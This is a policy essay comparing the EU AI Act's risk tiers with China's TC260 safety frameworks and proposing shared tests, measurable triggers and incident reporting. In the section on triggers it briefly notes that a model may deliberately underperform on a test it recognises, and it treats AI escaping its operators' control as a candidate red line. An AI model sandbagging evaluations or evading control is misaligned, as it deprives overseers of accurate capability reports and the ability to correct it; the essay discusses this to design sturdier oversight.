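The AI Act mainly protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The Chinese documents protect people too, but give more weight to social order and state security. The AI scale's published principles don't repeat the old computer protection scheme's limit on how high harm to individuals can be graded, but officials trained on that scheme may still apply its priorities.

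The clearest difference is "cognitive" risk, meaning harm to what people believe and how they think. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) lists two such risks in Framework 1.0. AI can reinforce "information cocoons", where recommendation systems show people only what they already like or agree with. It can also be used for "cognitive warfare", such as a foreign campaign that uses thousands of fake accounts to turn citizens against their government.

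The EU AI Act covers some of the same risks. Annex III lists systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, and Article 5 bans harmful manipulation. But these rules protect voters and people targeted by manipulation. Truthfully criticising a government does not move a chatbot into a higher EU risk tier, while in China its answers could count as a security problem.

Sheehan and Singer call control of politically sensitive content the "core driver" of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and effects on work as secondary concerns. The rules give good evidence for this. Article 1 of the *Deep Synthesis Provisions* (互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定, 2022) lists promoting "core socialist values" as its first purpose, ahead of national security and citizens' rights. The public-opinion test for filing is further evidence. DLA Piper adds that Framework 1.0 encourages companies to screen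 training data and outputs for material that conflicts with socialist ideology.

However, content control does little to explain the 2022 algorithm rules' ban on unfair pricing or their requirement that companies let users turn off personalised recommendations. Duan, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Main Line of Regulation for Human-like AI Interaction* (AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界) that the new measures are the first to treat emotional inducement by human-like AI as the core risk. That concern would make sense in any political system. Content control seems to explain which services must file better than it explains what companies must do for their users.

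A single Chinese grade may therefore cover very different risks. An application graded "major" might injure patients, or it might spread forbidden political views, and outsiders can't tell which unless the company also publishes the type of risk.

### Fixed lists or case-by-case grading

Some Chinese scholars think the EU's tiers are too rigid. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *AI Legislation: EU Experience and China's Path* (人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径), argue that the same system can carry different risks in different settings, so a fixed tier will regulate some uses too strictly and others too loosely. They would base the level on the size of the audience, the maturity of the technology, the probability and reach of an accident, and the interests at stake.

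One of their examples is the self-driving car. It may deserve a high risk level at first, they say, but if the technology and the roads improve, a permanent high-risk label would hold back a product that had become safe. They also worry that a strict reading of the ban on subliminal manipulation would prohibit ordinary recommendations on apps such as Douyin and Taobao. They would allow normal recommendations but ban practices such as renewing a subscription without the customer's consent.

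Both examples are weaker than they look. The Act leaves the detailed requirements for AI in cars to EU vehicle law, which regulators can adapt to that industry. The manipulation ban applies only where a technique materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, so it would rarely cover a suggestion to buy another pair of shoes. The companion chatbot supports the argument better. A text-only app that makes thousands of lonely people dependent on it can stay out of the high-risk tier because companionship is not on the list of high-risk uses.

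Xu and Zhang also criticize China, writing that its rules deal separately with algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI, mention grading only in passing and lack the standards to carry it out, so grading risks becoming a formality. The draft grading standard addresses part of this criticism, but it still lets companies make the estimates.

The best argument for listing high-risk uses in law is that it is hard to dispute whether a product is covered. The developer of a triage tool can find its product named in Annex III of the EU AI Act and start preparing, and an inspector can check the same entry. Under case-by-case grading, the inspector can check only the company's own estimate of the risk.

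Lists also give people something to rely on. Under Articles 85 and 86 of the Act (the latest changes are in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach, and people can demand an explanation when a decision based on most kinds of Annex III system seriously affects them. A job applicant rejected with the help of a high-risk system could ask what part the system played. The Chinese levels give people no comparable right, although other Chinese laws, such as the personal information law, give them some rights over automated decisions.

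The lists can also change. The Commission must review them regularly, and a European Commission report describes how its AI Office gathers evidence on possible changes. The Commission can amend Annex III, subject to objections from the Parliament and the Council, but adding a ban requires legislation, as it did in 2026. Changing the lists is slower than regrading one product, but each change covers every company at once.

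The 2026 postponement weakens the argument that the Act offers certainty, because the August deadline moved at the last moment, after some companies had prepared for it. The EU has also partly accepted the argument for sector-specific rules. Its 2026 regulation moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and required the Commission to add matching requirements to machinery law by August 2028. China, meanwhile, chose a fixed category when it wanted binding rules for companion chatbots.

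## Designing risk tiers that can work in several jurisdictions

China's five levels and the EU's tiers are set by different methods, and only the EU's tiers carry legal duties. A researcher who wants officials in Beijing and Brussels to use the same proposal therefore can't simply match each Chinese level to an EU tier. Mapping one system onto the other properly takes longer, but it shows where the two already agree.

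### Mapping one system onto the other

The mapping has four steps. Take the danger that an AI system helps someone make a biological weapon, which worries both sides.

The first step is to read the original-language text, because *anquan* means more than "safety". It covers national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. China Daily (2025) reports that Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory, in a commentary on the CAC's website, wrote that Framework 2.0 aims to protect all three. A common mistake is to read *anquan* as "safety" alone and conclude that TC260's frameworks are only about accidents and rogue machines.

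Official translations can also mislead. TC260 published Framework 3.0 in Chinese and English in one file. The English headings call the third family of risks "secondary" in one place and "derivative" in another, although the Chinese word (衍生) is the same. A passage of Framework 2.0 that Sheehan and Singer quote could cause a worse misreading. It discusses "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The passage is about dangerous knowledge reaching terrorists, but a reader who searches the English text for "loss of control" could easily take it for a warning about AI escaping its operators.

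Second, the researcher should record each text's legal force, to avoid treating a framework as law: who issued it, whether it binds anyone, from what date, and with what penalty. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) says the Chinese government issued Framework 3.0, which makes it sound like a regulation, but it is only guidance from a standards committee. In the EU AI Act, Recital 110 mentions biological risks, but recitals only explain a law. The binding duty is in Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

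Third, a researcher should match harms before levels. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) points out that existing frameworks organise risks along different dimensions: the AI Act classifies applications by risk level, while Framework 3.0 sorts the risks themselves into families. A researcher who paired the top levels of each scale would match "extremely serious" with "unacceptable", and might then wrongly tell Chinese officials that the EU bans any AI that could help make a pathogen. The EU deals with that danger mainly through its rules for general-purpose models. Some harms, such as "cognitive" risk, will have only a partial match, and the researcher should record the gap instead of treating them as equivalent.

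The researcher should compare duties only after that, because duties can be a misleading guide to what a government worries about most. In China, companion chatbots have their own binding AI rules and biological weapons do not, but regulators may have found chatbots easier to write AI rules for, and China also has a biosecurity law.

Comparing the Chinese and EU approaches is useful once they are matched by harm. For example, TC260's Framework 2.0 recommends that developers keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training. A European provider could use the same filtering to reduce a systemic risk, so a joint proposal could start with this measure.

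### Who the Chinese frameworks are for

A Chinese framework written for the country's own ministries and companies deserves more weight in this mapping than one written for foreign diplomats, because it is better evidence of the rules to come. A text for diplomats may mainly show how China wants to appear.

Sheehan and Singer find signs that Framework 2.0 is meant for both foreign and domestic audiences, but conclude that its audience is mainly domestic. TC260 linked the first edition to China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a 2023 diplomatic proposal, and published both editions in Chinese and English. But it released the second at the CAC's annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, and a week later China presented a different AI initiative at the UN General Assembly. The first edition had also led quickly to domestic standards.

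Framework 3.0 fits the same pattern. Xinhua repeats the link to the Global AI Governance Initiative, but reports that TC260 released the new edition at the opening of Cybersecurity Week. China had made its international pitch two months earlier at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Xi Jinping gave the keynote, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. The release came less than two weeks before Xi met Donald Trump in Washington, but TC260 had also published both earlier editions in September.

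The domestic evidence is stronger because new standards change what companies do, while a translation and a sentence about global consensus take little effort to produce. The frameworks are therefore a fairly good guide to what Chinese regulators may require, but a poor one to what China would accept in a treaty. A proposal probably has the best chance if TC260 could put it into a Chinese standard without mentioning the EU.

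### Start with the most severe risks

China and the EU should agree on the worst dangers first. Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, propose red lines for "intolerable" risks, such as highly autonomous systems escaping control or AI attacking power grids and financial networks. They would give countries more freedom on privacy and jobs, where societies want different things.

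The case for this order is that severe harms cross borders. A pathogen released in Shanghai could reach Paris within days, regardless of how either government views the risks of recruitment software. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations makes a similar point about China and the United States in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

But governments may not think the worst dangers are the most urgent. A major state-affiliated think tank in China gave loss of control over human-level AI a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the social enterprise Concordia AI. When American AI leaders called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", reports Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*

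This objection is serious, but two governments can agree on a red line without agreeing on how likely it is to be crossed. An official who thinks AI will never help terrorists make a pathogen loses little by agreeing that it must not do so. Official concern has also grown, as Framework 3.0's text on loss of control shows. Lee writes that China and the United States agreed at the Washington summit to hold talks on the most advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

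Neither country agreed to slow down, though, and McGuire doubts that China would make and keep strong commitments, so the first shared tier should be narrow. Help with biological weapons and attacks on power grids are good candidates because officials can describe exactly what must not happen. Loss of control is just as grave but harder to define, so the two sides could add it once they agree on tests for it.

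### Share the measurement, not the law

China and the EU could base their AI risk tiers on the same test and each decide what a result means in law. Drink-driving rules work in a similar way. Countries measure drivers' blood alcohol in much the same way but set different limits, so an experienced driver with 0.3 grams per litre is within the general limit in France but over the limit in China.

An argument by Qi Haotian, an international relations scholar at Peking University, helps explain why a shared measurement is easier to agree on than a shared level. In *Beyond Dualism* (超越二元论, 2025), Qi argues that relations between states on AI depend on how serious a risk is and how easily people can identify it:

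| | More serious risk | Less serious risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier to identify** | Cooperation to prevent disaster, as on AI and nuclear weapons | Joint development, as in smart factories |
| **Harder to identify** | Racing and confrontation, as on autonomous weapons | Cautious distance, as on AI's electricity use |

The table assumes that governments agree on how serious the risk is. When they don't, Qi expects the side that sees less danger to seek cooperation and the side that sees more to put up defences. For example, China and the EU treat data security as a serious risk, while the United States worries less about it. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, and a replacement came only after the United States had strengthened its protections.

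A shared label such as "high risk" could fail for the same reason. Qi lists AI in education and recruitment among the less serious risks, arguing that oversight and transparency can limit the bias. The EU AI Act lists many uses in both fields as high-risk. Chinese and European officials might argue for years over the right level for recruitment software, but they could agree much sooner on how to test whether it rejects women more often than equally qualified men.

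Qi argues that rivals may move from racing towards cooperation if a danger becomes easier to identify, which suggests that good tests have diplomatic value. But Qi chose typical cases to illustrate the theory, so they don't show how well it predicts new ones.

Yao and colleagues also recommend cooperating on evaluation tools and data formats, which they consider less politically sensitive than whole systems of rules. But tests are political too, because whoever writes a test decides which harms count. A European official could reject a test that marks a chatbot down for criticising a government, and a Chinese official could reject one that ignores such answers. Yao and colleagues write that China and the United States both try to establish their own testing systems and risk categories at home, then spread them abroad.

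The best reply is to limit the shared tests to harms that matched in the mapping, have both sides write those tests, and report a separate result for each harm. Each government could still add its own tests. This approach would leave much of "cognitive" risk without a common measure, but that is better than claiming to have one.

Incident reports would be a practical place to start. In September 2025 TC260 published a guide to classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents, according to *AI Safety in China*. The EU already requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. If China and the EU recorded deaths, injuries and outage lengths in the same way, officials could compare incidents without agreeing on penalties.

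### Choose triggers that both sides can measure

A trigger is a fact that moves a system into a higher tier. "Serious harm to social order" is a poor trigger for a shared scale because honest officials can disagree about whether it has happened. A test score or the amount of computation used in training is easier to check. The EU already uses training computation for general-purpose models, while TC260 still has not set a figure for its registration threshold.

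*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, June 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reports the conclusions of a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It says that tiers would ideally be defined by numbers, as in aviation and nuclear safety. For example, a 1 percent chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5 percent chance unacceptable. That could work for cyberattacks, because past attacks provide a baseline. Where numbers would be too uncertain, developers should grade systems against detailed scenarios, and where scenarios don't work either, by what the systems can do.

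The Oxford group also concluded that:

- developers should grade a system repeatedly, from before training until after release, because new tools can make an old model more dangerous;
- the grade should reflect attackers' abilities and the strength of safeguards as well as the model's own capabilities;
- common methods would help governments see the total risk from all companies;
- benefits should eventually count too, but nobody can yet measure them well enough.

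Caputo and colleagues add that the public and governments, not companies, should decide how much risk is acceptable. That fits a shared scale well, since China and the EU could use the same numbers and set different limits on acceptable risk. The group did not claim to have a finished standard, and the memo doesn't discuss China.

A Chinese framework already grades models by capability instead of application. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published it in July 2025 as a voluntary example for developers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the framework's two thresholds. As a model approaches a "yellow line", the developer should add protection and oversight. Crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on further development or release. A model crosses one of the red lines if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread.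 Developers check for this with tests such as WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions.

In the laboratory's first results, published in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), no model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, but none crossed it for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. For the current edition, an incremental update called F1.5, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reassessed five types of risk in February 2026. Newer models may be more dangerous. In August, Concordia AI reported that the risk indices on its separate monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

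Jurisdictions can share the framework's tests more easily than its red lines. A Chinese and a European laboratory can give a model the same biology questions and compare scores. But a high score doesn't prove that the model would help a novice make a pathogen, because the novice would also need materials, equipment and practical skill. The Oxford group wanted tiers to account for such real-world conditions.

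Frameworks can also use the same term differently. On AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* page, "systemic risks" are those that arise from widespread use of AI, beyond the direct risks of a single model's capabilities. In the EU AI Act, systemic risk comes specifically from the capabilities of the most powerful models. If a bilingual proposal used the term without defining it, the two sides could agree to different things.

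Measurable triggers can also be gamed. A developer can keep training computation just below the limit, and a model may deliberately do badly on a test it recognises. A proposal can make gaming harder by using several triggers, any one of which is enough. Computation could decide which models need testing, test results could set the tier, and a serious incident could prompt a review of the grade.

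The Oxford group also recommends safety buffers, which should be larger at higher tiers and where measurements are less certain. Suppose the upper tier begins at a score of 60 percent and the test can be wrong by up to ten points. A model that scores 52 percent should then go into the upper tier, because its true score could be as high as 62 percent.

Outside testers can help too, and China already has some. The Chinese developer DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published in November 2026. Concordia AI says that it designed and ran the tests itself, that DeepSeek could not veto the findings, and that its pay did not depend on them.

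The trigger also has to come early enough. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers models whose trained parameters anyone can download. A developer can't recall downloaded copies, so a proposal for China and the EU should require the decisive tests before release.
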